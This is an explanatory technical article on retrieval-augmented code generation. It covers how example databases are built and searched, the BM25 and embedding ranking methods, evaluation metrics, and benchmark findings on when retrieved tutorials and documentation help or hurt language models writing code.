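# Retrieving tutorials and worked examples for code generation by language models: what it fixes and what it leaves unreliable

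## How a model is given worked examples to write code from

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with text that it did not see in training, or saw too rarely to reproduce. Before the model writes anything, a program searches a database for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the prompt, the text the model works from. When the task is to write code, the database is called an example database and usually holds tutorials, documentation with example calls, solved problems or past bug fixes. The model then writes its program with a few of those examples in the prompt.

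### What training leaves out

Models that write code are trained on a great deal of public code, but some functions appear in it far more often than others. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and checked whether a model's call was valid, meaning that it named the right function and passed arguments the function accepts. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of the functions with more than 100 appearances and 39% of those with ten or fewer. For StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the figures were 84% and 12%. Some of the invalid calls were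 to functions that do not exist.

Private code is a harder case because a company's internal library never enters a public training set, however heavily its engineers use it. Such libraries are also hard for outsiders to study. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had no access to representative proprietary libraries for *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, so they used four less common open-source ones instead. Each is imported in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with 5.3 million for the popular library Pandas.

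Interfaces can also change after a model is trained. A function may keep its name but gain or lose an argument, and the model goes on producing the old call. In *DocPrompting*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022) argued that training on existing code can never keep up with such changes, because new functions appear all the time and even a familiar function may take an argument that was in no training example. A retrieval database is much easier to update than a model.

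That last idea comes from question answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. Its system combined a search over Wikipedia with BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters. In a test that bears directly on changed interfaces, Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They changed only the copy of Wikipedia it searched, without retraining the system. With the copy from the right year, it answered 70% of the questions correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's copy, it answered 12% and 4% correctly.

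Others had already retrieved code snippets, and Zhou and colleagues applied the method to code documentation. They tested it on Python questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where every task needed at least one function absent from the training examples. CodeT5, a code model from 2021, produced 9% of those unseen functions without documentation and 18% with it. On the 100 tasks that had tests to run, the share it solved rose from roughly 5.5% to 8.3%. These figures are low by present standards. The researchers also compared documentation with worked examples on Bash commands, using a test set whose commands appeared nowhere in the pool of examples. The model GPT-Neo-1.3B matched the reference exactly in 9.1% of cases with manual pages and in 2.8% with retrieved examples. No retrieved example could show the command a task called for, so the gap reflects the pool's coverage more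 than the worth of examples.

### From a pile of documents to a running program

The first step is to decide what goes into the database. Zhou and colleagues collected 35,763 documents for Python, one per function, and for Bash, 400,000 paragraphs from 1,879 manuals.

The system then cuts each document into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia every 100 words, regardless of content, which gave them 21 million chunks. That works tolerably for encyclopedia prose, but in a tutorial, a fixed-length cut can separate an import line from the call that depends on it. The alternative is to follow the structure of the material and store one function, one section or one whole tutorial per chunk. Bigger chunks keep examples whole, but they fill the prompt faster and mix several topics under one entry. Later experiments with CodeRAG-Bench and with a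 single tutorial collection have measured this trade-off.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Chen and colleagues used two such models, which produce 3,072 and 3,584 numbers per text. Developers train embedding models to give related texts similar lists. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on pairs of a request and the documentation that answers it, until the two members of a pair got similar lists and texts from different pairs got dissimilar ones. A vector store holds the lists and returns those nearest to a given one. Lewis and colleagues had 21 million entries, and comparing every question with all of them would have been slow, so they used an index that finds approximately the nearest entries without looking at every one.

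When a request arrives, the system embeds it the same way, scores the chunks against it and keeps the k best (the top-k). Zhou and colleagues kept ten. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates before the top-k are chosen.

The chosen chunks go into the prompt. Chen and colleagues put the numbered documents first, then an instruction to use them to complete the problem, then the unfinished code and the output it should produce. The prompt can include all or only part of each document. Jain and colleagues compared these options on StarCoder2-3B, taking the documentation from the gold document, the one that holds what the task needs, so that search errors played no part. Without documentation, 42% of the calls were valid. A prose description of the function raised this to 53%, and a bare list of its required and optional arguments raised it to 87%. The list took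 about 53 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text). The full documentation page took 685 tokens and reached 89%.

The model then writes the program, and in any setup worth trusting something runs it.

### Two ways to rank

Dense retrieval ranks chunks by the nearness of their embeddings to that of the query. The usual measure is cosine similarity. Write $u$ for the query's embedding and $v$ for the chunk's, each a list of $m$ numbers:

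$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of each list's magnitude, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the numerator alone.

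BM25 is older and uses no embeddings. It scores a chunk by the query words it contains, and rare words count for more. Several variants are in circulation. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets out the one from the search library Lucene, which for a query $Q$ with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and a chunk $D$ is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathrm{IDF}(w_i)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TF}(w_i,D)}{\mathrm{TF}(w_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

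$$\mathrm{IDF}(w_i)=\ln\left(\frac{|C|-\mathrm{DF}(w_i)+0.5}{\mathrm{DF}(w_i)+0.5}+1\right)$$

$|Q|$ is the number of words in the query. $\mathrm{TF}(w_i,D)$ is the number of times the word $w_i$ occurs in the chunk, $|D|$ is the chunk's length in words, and $L_{avg}$ is the average chunk length in the collection $C$. $|C|$ is the number of chunks in the collection, and $\mathrm{DF}(w_i)$ is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for a word found in few chunks and close to zero for a word found in nearly all of them.

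The two remaining constants are $k_1$ and $b$. The fraction in the first formula approaches 1 as a word repeats, without reaching it, and $k_1$ sets how quickly the effect of further repeats shrinks. The constant $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a long chunk's length lowers its score. Typical values are 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for $b$.

The two methods can give completely different results, as an invented example shows. A user wants to "save table without header", and the database holds three chunks of nine words each. Suppose the embedding model produces only two numbers per text, and the query's are (4, 3).

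| Chunk | BM25 | Embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write a frame to csv and omit column names | 0 | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| B: save a table with its header in bold type | 0.97 | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| C: read a table from a csv file on disk | 0.19 | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The BM25 scores here use $k_1$ = 1.5. All the chunks are equally long, so the length term drops out, and a word that occurs once in a chunk contributes its IDF times 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. "Save" and "header" each occur in one of the three chunks, which gives them an IDF of 0.98. "Table" occurs in two and has an IDF of 0.47. Chunk B has all three words and scores 0.4 × (0.98 + 0.98 + 0.47) = 0.97. Chunk C has only "table" and scores 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19. Chunk A, the one that answers the request, shares no words with it and scores 0. Cosine similarity ranks chunk A first, with a score of (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96.

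With k = 1, BM25 would give the model an example of printing a header in bold. This is a mismatched example, which covers the right topic but shows a different use from the one the task requires. BM25 can do better than an embedding model when the query contains an exact function name, because it retrieves the chunks with that name, while an embedding model may place three similarly named functions almost equally close to the query.

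### Scoring the search and scoring the code

Recall@k is the share of tasks for which the right document is among the top k results. In the invented example, recall@1 is 1 for dense retrieval and 0 for BM25.

On real data, the gap between BM25 and embedding models depends a good deal on who wrote the queries. Zhou and colleagues found a recall@10 of 60% on their Bash tasks for both BM25 and their best embedding model. On the Stack Overflow questions, BM25 fell to 10%, while the best embedding model reached 56%. They attribute the difference to vocabulary, because people wrote the Bash requests from existing commands and manuals, whereas someone asking on a forum often lacks the right words. Without training on pairs, the same embedding model got only 12% on the forum questions. Dense retrieval therefore does not always beat keyword search, and BM25 is still useful. *Hierarchical BM25* (Deshpande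 and Sundararaman, 2026) describes a version for a billion documents that keeps about 4.4 GB in memory, compared with about 400 GB for an ordinary index, but its choice of which documents to score is approximate.

Recall@k ignores order within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes it into account. Each retrieved document has a relevance grade $rel_i$, often just 1 or 0, and the metric divides the grade by a discount that grows with the rank $i$:

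$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

If only one document is right, nDCG is 1 when that document is ranked first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third. In the example above, both methods have a recall@3 of 1, but the nDCG@3 is 1 for dense retrieval and 0.5 for BM25.

Neither metric looks at the program. For that the usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that the first program solves, where solving means passing a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the case for running code over comparing its text with a reference solution. Countless different programs do the same job, and when they computed BLEU, a score of textual overlap, correct and incorrect programs often got much the same values.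 Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, which Kulal and colleagues had already used in 2019. Generating only k programs per task gives a noisy estimate of it, so Chen and colleagues generate more. For each task they take $n$ programs (200 in their tests), count the $c$ that pass, and compute

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

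The subtracted term is the fraction of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a task on which 50 of 200 programs pass, so pass@1 is 0.25. The guide gives pass@10 as 0.94, but the formula gives 0.95. The guide's figure matches the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰, which Chen and colleagues show to be a biased estimate.

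How strict a pass is depends on the tests used. Chen and colleagues had an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and Zhou and colleagues had about two. Jain and colleagues measured valid calls, which is an even weaker standard because a call with acceptable arguments can still do the wrong thing.

### One search or many

The systems described so far retrieve once, using the request as the search query, and the model writes code from the top k results. Jain and colleagues added a second round, in which the model first drafts a call, the system searches with that draft, and the model writes again with the results in the prompt. The draft can be a useful query even when it is wrong, because it tends to contain words close to those of the real function. The user has to wait for the model to generate twice.

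A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands, including searches, and reacting to the output. It may search several times or not at all. For example, if the program stops with an error about an unknown argument, the agent can search for that argument, open a tutorial, change the line and run the program again.

Experiments are harder to interpret when an agent does the searching. A single search produces one ranked list per task, and recall@k is enough to describe it. An agent has no fixed query and can recover from a bad first result, so a hit has to mean that it found the right example at some point before finishing. The fair comparison also changes, because an agent without the example database can still use the error messages.

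### What a hit is worth

Whether the search succeeds and whether the code works are separate matters, and one line of arithmetic connects them:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{hit})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{hit})+P(\text{miss})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{miss})$$

A hit means that the right document is in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues give a more general formula, which sums over every possible set of retrieved documents. The formula here divides those sets into two groups, hits and misses.

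In a hypothetical case, the search hits on 70% of tasks, and the model is correct 85% of the time after a hit and 25% of the time after a miss. Its overall accuracy is P(correct) = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.67. If the no-retrieval baseline, the same model on the same tasks with nothing retrieved, is 35%, retrieval nearly doubles the success rate. But accuracy after a miss is ten points below the baseline, which suggests that a wrong example is worse than none. Of the 33 failures per hundred tasks, 22.5 follow a miss and 10.5 follow a hit, and better search would not remove those 10.5.

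The same formula gives the hit rate above which retrieval helps. With these numbers, it is 1 in 6. For a stronger model that scores 0.80 unaided, 0.85 after a hit and 0.70 after a miss (also invented numbers), it is 2 in 3. The better a model already does on a kind of task, the higher the hit rate has to be for retrieval to help.

The tasks on which search fails to find a relevant example may also be the harder ones, so a low score on them doesn't by itself show that the failed search did harm. To show that, an experimenter has to compare the score with the baseline's score on those same tasks, rather than with its average over the whole benchmark.

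Jain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting the hit rate themselves. They gave the model one document per task, which was the right one half the time and otherwise another document that BM25 had ranked highly. GPT-4o's share of valid calls rose from 39% unaided to 48% for rare functions, but fell from 94% to 55% for common ones. If GPT-4o did at least as well with the right document as with none, and the half-and-half split held among the common functions, then at most about 16% of its calls to them were valid when it got the wrong document. StarCoder2-3B, a far weaker model, fell less on common functions, from 84% to 67%, and needed a hit rate above 80% to return to its baseline.

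Retrieval misses need not always do so much harm. The question-answering system of Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% of answers right on one benchmark when no retrieved document contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024), also on question answering, found that models answered many questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, though in many other cases they answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

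A model can also write incorrect code when the search finds the right page. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, the task was to write a table to a file without its column names. The search found the page for the correct function, `to_csv`, and also the page for its counterpart, `read_csv`. With both pages in the prompt, CodeT5 called `to_csv`, but the second page led it to pass `skiprows=1`, an argument that belongs to `read_csv`.

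Jain and colleagues tried searching only when the model seemed to need it, using the same half-wrong retriever. Their system fetched documentation only if the function in the model's draft was missing from the index or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, this triggered a search for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. Across all tasks, 75% of GPT-4o's calls were valid, compared with 66% with no retrieval and 51% with retrieval every time.

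## Tutorials compared with four other sources: CodeRAG-Bench

Early work on retrieval for code usually searched one kind of text, such as library documentation or the files of a single repository. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds, including tutorials, on the same tasks. They released the benchmark in June 2024 and published a revised version at the NAACL conference in April 2025. All the language models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models perform.

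### Tasks, sources and models

The tasks are all in Python and come from existing benchmarks. HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500) require short functions that need little beyond the language itself. LiveCodeBench (400) has problems that coding websites published after the models' training data ended. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems on seven popular libraries, and ODEX has 945 problems on 79 libraries. In RepoEval (373), the model fills in a function missing from a real repository, and in SWE-bench Lite (300), it writes a patch for a reported bug.

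The tutorials are 79,400 pages from GeeksforGeeks, W3Schools, Tutorialspoint and Towards Data Science, which Wang and colleagues took from a large web crawl. The pages mix code snippets with explanation and average about 1,500 tokens. The other four sources are 34,000 pages of library documentation, 23.5 million Stack Overflow posts, 1.7 million GitHub files and 1,100 solved problems, each of which is the text of a HumanEval or MBPP task followed by its solution.

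For retrieval, Wang and colleagues compared BM25 with nine embedding models, three of them built for code. They generated programs with ten language models: StarCoder2-7B, CodeGemma-7B, two sizes each of CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder, Llama3-8B, Command-R, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. In the main runs, the prompt contained the five top-ranked documents followed by the task, and the model wrote one program per task. With only one attempt per task, a difference of a few solved problems can easily be due to chance.

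CodeRAG-Bench did not test every combination of model, source and dataset. It tested tutorials with only StarCoder2, GPT-4o and four Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 models, and only on HumanEval, ODEX and RepoEval.

### What a gold document contains

To estimate what perfect search would achieve, Wang and colleagues also gave the models gold documents, whose contents vary widely by task. For HumanEval and MBPP, the gold document includes the solution, so the model only has to copy it. For RepoEval, it is a 20-line snippet of the missing function. For DS-1000 and ODEX, it is the documentation of the functions in the reference solution, between one and two pages per problem, and the model still has to work out how to use them.

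With the solution in the prompt, StarCoder2's score on HumanEval rose from 31.7% to 94.5% and GPT-4o's from 75.6% to 92.6%. Command-R, which its developer had optimised for retrieval, rose from 43.3% to 51.2%, so it still failed almost half the problems when given the solutions. Documentation had a much smaller effect. On DS-1000, no model gained more than 4.3 points from the gold documentation pages, and GPT-4o fell from 52.7% to 51.2%.

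Retrieval can also score higher than it does with gold documents. On MBPP, StarCoder2 solved 34.8% of problems with the gold document and between 50.4% and 53.4% with solutions to other problems, after Wang and colleagues had removed the right answer from the database. With nothing retrieved, it solved 10.4% according to one of their tables and 2.4% according to another. The solutions to other problems probably helped more because StarCoder2 often failed to produce an answer in the expected form, and retrieving five solved problems gave it five examples of that form.

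None of the gold documents are tutorials, so the results show whether tutorials changed the share of correct programs but not how often the search found the best tutorial.

### Why search scores ranged from 5 to 100

On HumanEval, all ten search methods had an nDCG@10 between 98 and 100 out of 100. On DS-1000, the scores ranged from 5.2 for BM25 to 33.1 for Voyage-code, a commercial embedding model for code. On ODEX, they ranged from 6.7 for BM25 to 37.1 for SFR-Mistral, an open embedding model with 7 billion parameters.

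HumanEval barely tested search, because the query was the text of the problem, the right document began with that same text, and there were only 164 documents to choose from. *SACL* (2025) reports that when the code documents in HumanEval and MBPP were altered without changing what the code did, search models were worse at finding them.

Finding the right documentation page among 34,000 is much more like what a real system has to do. One ODEX problem reads "sending http headers to `client`", and its gold document is the page for `socket.socket.send`, which describes sending data through a socket and doesn't mention HTTP, headers or clients. The search is also difficult because the pages contain a lot of boilerplate and a page from the right library can still describe the wrong function, according to HAKARI-Bench's *NanoCodeRAG / NanoCodeRAGLibraryDocumentationSolutions*, a later search test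 built from the same documentation.

BM25 did far better when the query was code. On RepoEval, it scored 93.2, while the five general-purpose open embedding models scored between 77.5 and 83.8. *Practical Code RAG at Scale* also reports, on other tasks, that BM25 worked best when the query was code and commercial embedding models worked best when it was a description in ordinary language, though the embedding models took about 100 times as long. Wang and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds for a BM25 search and 113 milliseconds for one with SFR-Mistral.

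Embedding models have improved since, but their performance is still uneven. In *CORE-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-4B had an nDCG@10 of 72.7 on code understanding and 18.3 on finding the code to edit for a reported issue. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), which is stricter, a retrieved snippet counts as correct only if it passes tests. With the best embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, the first result passed for 33.1% of queries. The top five included a passing snippet for 99.7% of queries, but on average only one of the five passed, so a language model given all five also reads about four snippets that fail.

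### Documentation for popular and rare libraries

Retrieved documentation clearly hurt performance on DS-1000. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 43.7% of the 1,000 problems with nothing retrieved and between 36.7% and 37.4% with documentation, depending on the search method. That is at least 63 fewer problems.

Poor search does not explain much here. Voyage-code had an nDCG six times that of BM25, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored 37.4% with Voyage-code and 36.9% with BM25. It reached only 42.9% with gold documents, so even perfect search would not have made documentation worth adding. Wang and colleagues suggest that powerful models had already memorised the common libraries that these problems use.

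StarCoder2's score rose instead, from 29.2% to between 33.4% and 36.7%. It gained less than a point from the gold pages, so it is doubtful that the content of the documentation caused this rise. DeepSeekCoder-7B started 12 points above StarCoder2, yet with each of the four search methods (before any reranking) the two models' scores are within 0.1 points of each other. Such close agreement in all four cases is unlikely for two such different models, so there may be a mistake in the runs or in the table.

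If documentation failed to help because the models already knew the libraries, it should help more with rare ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on ODEX-hard, the subset of ODEX problems that use the 20 least common libraries. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 17.2% to 24.1% with BM25, and DeepSeekCoder-7B made the same gain with OpenAI's embedding model and a reranker. Both models did as well as they had with gold documents. Wang and colleagues report that most search methods gave a relative improvement of 20.3% to 40.1%.

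CodeRAG-Bench does not give the size of the subset, but every score on it is a multiple of 1/29, so it almost certainly has 29 problems. That would mean the models solved five without documentation and seven with it, and that the improvement of 20.3% to 40.1% is a difference of one or two problems. With another search method, GPT-3.5-turbo solved only four. If the two extra problems were the only results that changed, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, both would be gains one time in four.

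The gold-document runs give somewhat better evidence. With the gold pages, eight of the ten models did better on ODEX-hard and none did worse. Across all ten models, correct answers rose from 53 to 68 out of 290 attempts. This gain is in the expected direction, but it is much weaker evidence than 290 independent trials would give, because all ten models attempted the same 29 problems. Chen and colleagues, who built on the benchmark's idea, later found consistent gains on their four less common libraries.

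### Tutorials against the other sources

Wang and colleagues compared the sources by searching them one at a time and giving the model the first 500 tokens of each retrieved document. These are GPT-4o's pass@1 scores, with OpenAI's embedding model doing the search:

| Source searched | HumanEval | ODEX | RepoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 44.6 | 32.4 |
| Tutorials | 90.2 | 44.2 | 28.7 |
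| Library documentation | 90.9 | 47.6 | 27.8 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 91.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| GitHub files | 84.8 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| Solved problems | 94.5 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Best document from each of the five | 95.1 | 39.6 | 30.3 |

With tutorials, GPT-4o wrote 24 more correct programs on HumanEval, scored almost the same on ODEX and scored 3.7 points lower on RepoEval. The RepoEval result is unsurprising, because a public tutorial doesn't explain how the rest of a particular repository works. With snippets from the repository itself, GPT-4o scored 62.2%.

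The ODEX result matters more for anyone who wants to use tutorials, because these are the everyday library questions that tutorials are supposed to answer. GPT-4o had the mildest outcome of the five commercial models:

| Model | HumanEval, nothing retrieved | HumanEval, tutorials | ODEX, nothing retrieved | ODEX, tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.6 | 90.2 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74.4 | 77.4 | 48.5 | 39.2 |
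| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.9 | 66.5 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.0 | 75.0 | 50.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.9 | 79.9 | 57.2 | 45.6 |

All five models did worse on ODEX with tutorials, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest score without them, lost the most. For the much weaker StarCoder2, the outcome depended on the search method. Its score was 14.6% without tutorials, 13.4% with BM25, 14.1% with OpenAI's embedding model and 15.7% with GIST-large, an open embedding model. GIST-large was also the only method with which tutorials helped StarCoder2 on HumanEval, where it solved five more problems.

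Wang and colleagues read through failed programs and found that most models tended to copy functions from the retrieved text, sometimes overwriting the function they had to write. These models also wrote over-complicated programs that often failed the tests. In one case, the task was to find the values shared by two pandas series, `s1` and `s2`. The search returned an image-processing library's page on `join_segmentations(s1, s2)`, which combines two ways of dividing an image into regions. The model imported that function and returned its result. The page misled the model because it used the same variable names and described a vaguely similar operation.

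A retrieved example can also help without matching the task. Another ODEX problem was to split a string with a regular expression. The search found a solved problem that uses Python's `re` module to put spaces before capital letters, and the model then wrote a correct call to `re.split`. Solved problems beat documentation on ODEX for both GPT-4o and StarCoder2, and Wang and colleagues think this is because the examples show a library in use even when the task is different. However, none of the Claude and Gemini models gained from solved problems on ODEX, so the advantage may not carry over to other models.

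Extra text can also cause simpler errors. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes indentation and type errors that were rare or absent without retrieval, and recommends leaving out the retrieved text when the match looks doubtful.

### Tutorials that discuss the test problem

GPT-4o's jump on HumanEval, apparently the best result for tutorials in the benchmark, is weak evidence of how much retrieval would help with problems that no tutorial covers. Wang and colleagues examined the retrieved pages and found that many tutorials and Stack Overflow posts were about the exact test problem, with code and a detailed explanation. This is leakage, which means that the database contains the answer to a test task or something very close to it. Such pages do help programmers who happen to find them.

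Retrieving a problem's own solution can greatly raise a model's score. StarCoder2 with BM25 scored 97.6% on HumanEval in the comparison of sources, where Wang and colleagues evidently left these solutions in the database of solved problems. It scored 43.9% when they removed each problem's own solution. They did not remove the tutorials that contained answers, so nobody knows how many of GPT-4o's 24 extra problems came from those tutorials.

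Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, though. Library documentation rarely discusses HumanEval problems, yet it raised GPT-4o's score slightly more than tutorials did. When the database held the solutions, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 72.0% to 91.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 82.9% to 95.7%, so both models could use a retrieved answer. But with tutorials, Flash gained three points and Pro lost three. If the tutorials had contained many usable answers, both should have gained more.

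GPT-4o may have lost points in the unaided run because of the form of its answers, and almost any added text may have changed that form. A run with irrelevant pages of the same length would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues report none. Without such a run, the rise from 75.6% to 90.2% is poor evidence that GPT-4o learned anything from the tutorials.

LiveCodeBench offers a cleaner comparison because its problems are newer and the database held no solutions to them. Wang and colleagues did not test tutorials on it. GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 33.5% and 35.8% with solved problems as examples and 35.3% without them, which amounts to no effect.

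### Cutting the pages into chunks

To measure the trade-off between long and short chunks, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of putting long documents into the prompt. They could leave the documents whole, keep only the first 500 tokens of each, or have a reranker choose the best 500-token chunk from each retrieved document. They could also cut up all the documents beforehand and search the chunks directly. On HumanEval, the pass@1 scores were:

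| What went into the prompt | Tutorials | Documentation | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 6.7 | 17.7 | 28.0 | 3.7 |
| First 500 tokens of each | 27.4 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Chunk chosen by the reranker | 9.1 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| Chunks cut before the search | 31.1 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 29.3 |

Wang and colleagues do not name the language model or the search method behind these numbers, but the model is almost certainly StarCoder2 and the search method BM25. The first version of the paper has the table in its discussion of StarCoder2. The scores for the first 500 tokens of tutorials, documentation and GitHub files also exactly match those of StarCoder2 with BM25 in the comparison of sources. Only the Stack Overflow score differs, at 30.5% in this table and 32.9% in the comparison.

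StarCoder2 solved 52 of 164 problems (31.7%) with nothing retrieved, 11 with whole tutorials in the prompt, and 51 with tutorial chunks cut beforehand. Cutting beforehand, the best way of cutting tutorials, thus removed almost all the harm whole pages did but didn't improve on retrieving nothing. The largest gain from any source was three problems, with Stack Overflow chunks.

Whole documents may have overflowed StarCoder2's limit of about 16,000 tokens. If the prompt held five documents, as in the main runs, five average GitHub files would total more than 25,000 tokens. Five average tutorials would total only 7,500 and five documentation pages fewer than 5,000, which should fit. Some pages are much longer than average, but adding documentation still nearly halved StarCoder2's correct answers, so the amount of irrelevant text probably reduced its accuracy too.

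The strangest result came from using a reranker to choose the most relevant chunk of each tutorial, which gave 9.1%, far below the 27.4% from taking the beginning. Badly placed cuts cannot fully explain this, because chunks cut before the search can have them too, and those did best. The reranker itself is the most likely cause. It also lowered other HumanEval scores when it reordered whole solved problems, from 68.9% to 53.0% for DeepSeekCoder-7B and from 73.8% to 64.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On RepoEval, it raised all three models' scores slightly.

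Wang and colleagues also varied how much of each document to keep, from 200 to 1,500 tokens. About 800 tokens worked best for most sources and 200 for Stack Overflow posts, and they conclude that chunks of 200 to 800 tokens often work best. HumanEval is a poor test of chunk size for tutorials because its problems require little knowledge of libraries, so a chunk can do well there just by not distracting the model. Later work on the same collection restructured the pages.

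Adding more documents also helped only up to a point. Wang and colleagues tried one to ten documents, and five gave the best results in most settings, even though StarCoder2 could read about four times as much text as DeepSeekCoder. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that code generation results were often best with three.

### Results on later models

Nobody seems to have published a full run of CodeRAG-Bench on models from 2025 or 2026. In January 2026, the benchmark's project page still listed instructions for leaderboard submissions as available "soon". Others have reused parts of the benchmark, but only to test search, so those results don't show how current models use the tutorials they are given.

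The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which used a different benchmark to test seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on writing whole Python classes from real projects. The target classes dated from after the models' training cutoffs, and the retrieved examples were older classes, which limits leakage. The examples brought no significant gain when the task fully described what the code should do. With partial descriptions, the significant gains were between 4.2% and 6.9%, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with the examples. The examples were project code rather than tutorials, but the modest gains fit what Wang and colleagues saw with stronger models on familiar material.

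## Documentation examples for four less common Python libraries

The CodeRAG-Bench results left it unclear whether documentation helps with rare libraries, because only about 29 of the problems used such libraries. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test on 1,017 functions from four libraries that relatively few public programs import. They also deleted parts of the documents and planted errors in them to see what the models relied on.

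### One missing line per task

Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas are data-analysis libraries. Ivy offers a single set of functions for machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Chen and colleagues took 330 functions each from Polars and Ibis, 238 from Ivy and 119 from GeoPandas. They chose libraries whose documentation has separate sections for a description, a parameter list and example code. The documents average between 140 and 309 tokens, depending on the library. They stored each document whole and gave each library its own database, so a search covered a few hundred documents, compared with 34,000 in CodeRAG-Bench.

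The tasks come from the documentation's own examples. For each function, Chen and colleagues picked an example at random, ran it and recorded the result. They then removed the line that calls the function, along with everything after it. The model has to write the missing line. The task for `ivy.add` opens with this code:

```python
import ivy
x = ivy.array([1, 2, 3])
y = ivy.array([4, 5, 6])
```

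The prompt continues with a placeholder for the missing line, the expected output `ivy.array([5, 7, 9])`, and an instruction to complete the code with a library function. The original line calls `ivy.add(x, y)`.

An answer passes if it runs and gives the same result as the original line. That amounts to one test per task, so a different function that happens to produce the same numbers would also pass.

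The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 and 7 billion parameters (Qwen-32B and Qwen-7B). All four date from 2024.

### Gains with the answer in the document

Compared with no retrieval, giving the four models the five documents that BM25 ranked highest raised the average share of tasks they solved from 18% to 59% for Polars, 19% to 57% for Ibis, 22% to 63% for GeoPandas and 41% to 76% for Ivy. Chen and colleagues report these as relative gains, which range from 83% for Ivy to 220% for Polars. In percentage points, the gains are much closer together, at 34 to 41. Ivy's relative gain is small mainly because the models solved more of its tasks without retrieval. They probably did so because its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow.

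The models differed a good deal. These are the percentages of Ibis tasks they solved:

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Only the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 23.0 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 62.7 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.8 | 44.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.8 | 53.6 | 62.7 |

All these gains are upper limits by design. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each function a document that contained the example from which they had built the task, including the missing line. The document for `ivy.add`, for instance, shows the same two arrays as the task and then the call. A model could therefore pass by finding the example that starts like the task and copying its next line. Someone writing a new program will rarely find the exact line they need in the documentation.

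The failures are more surprising than the gains because the documentation made the tasks so easy. On Ibis, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen-7B failed more than a third of the tasks even when the prompt held a single short document with the answer in it.

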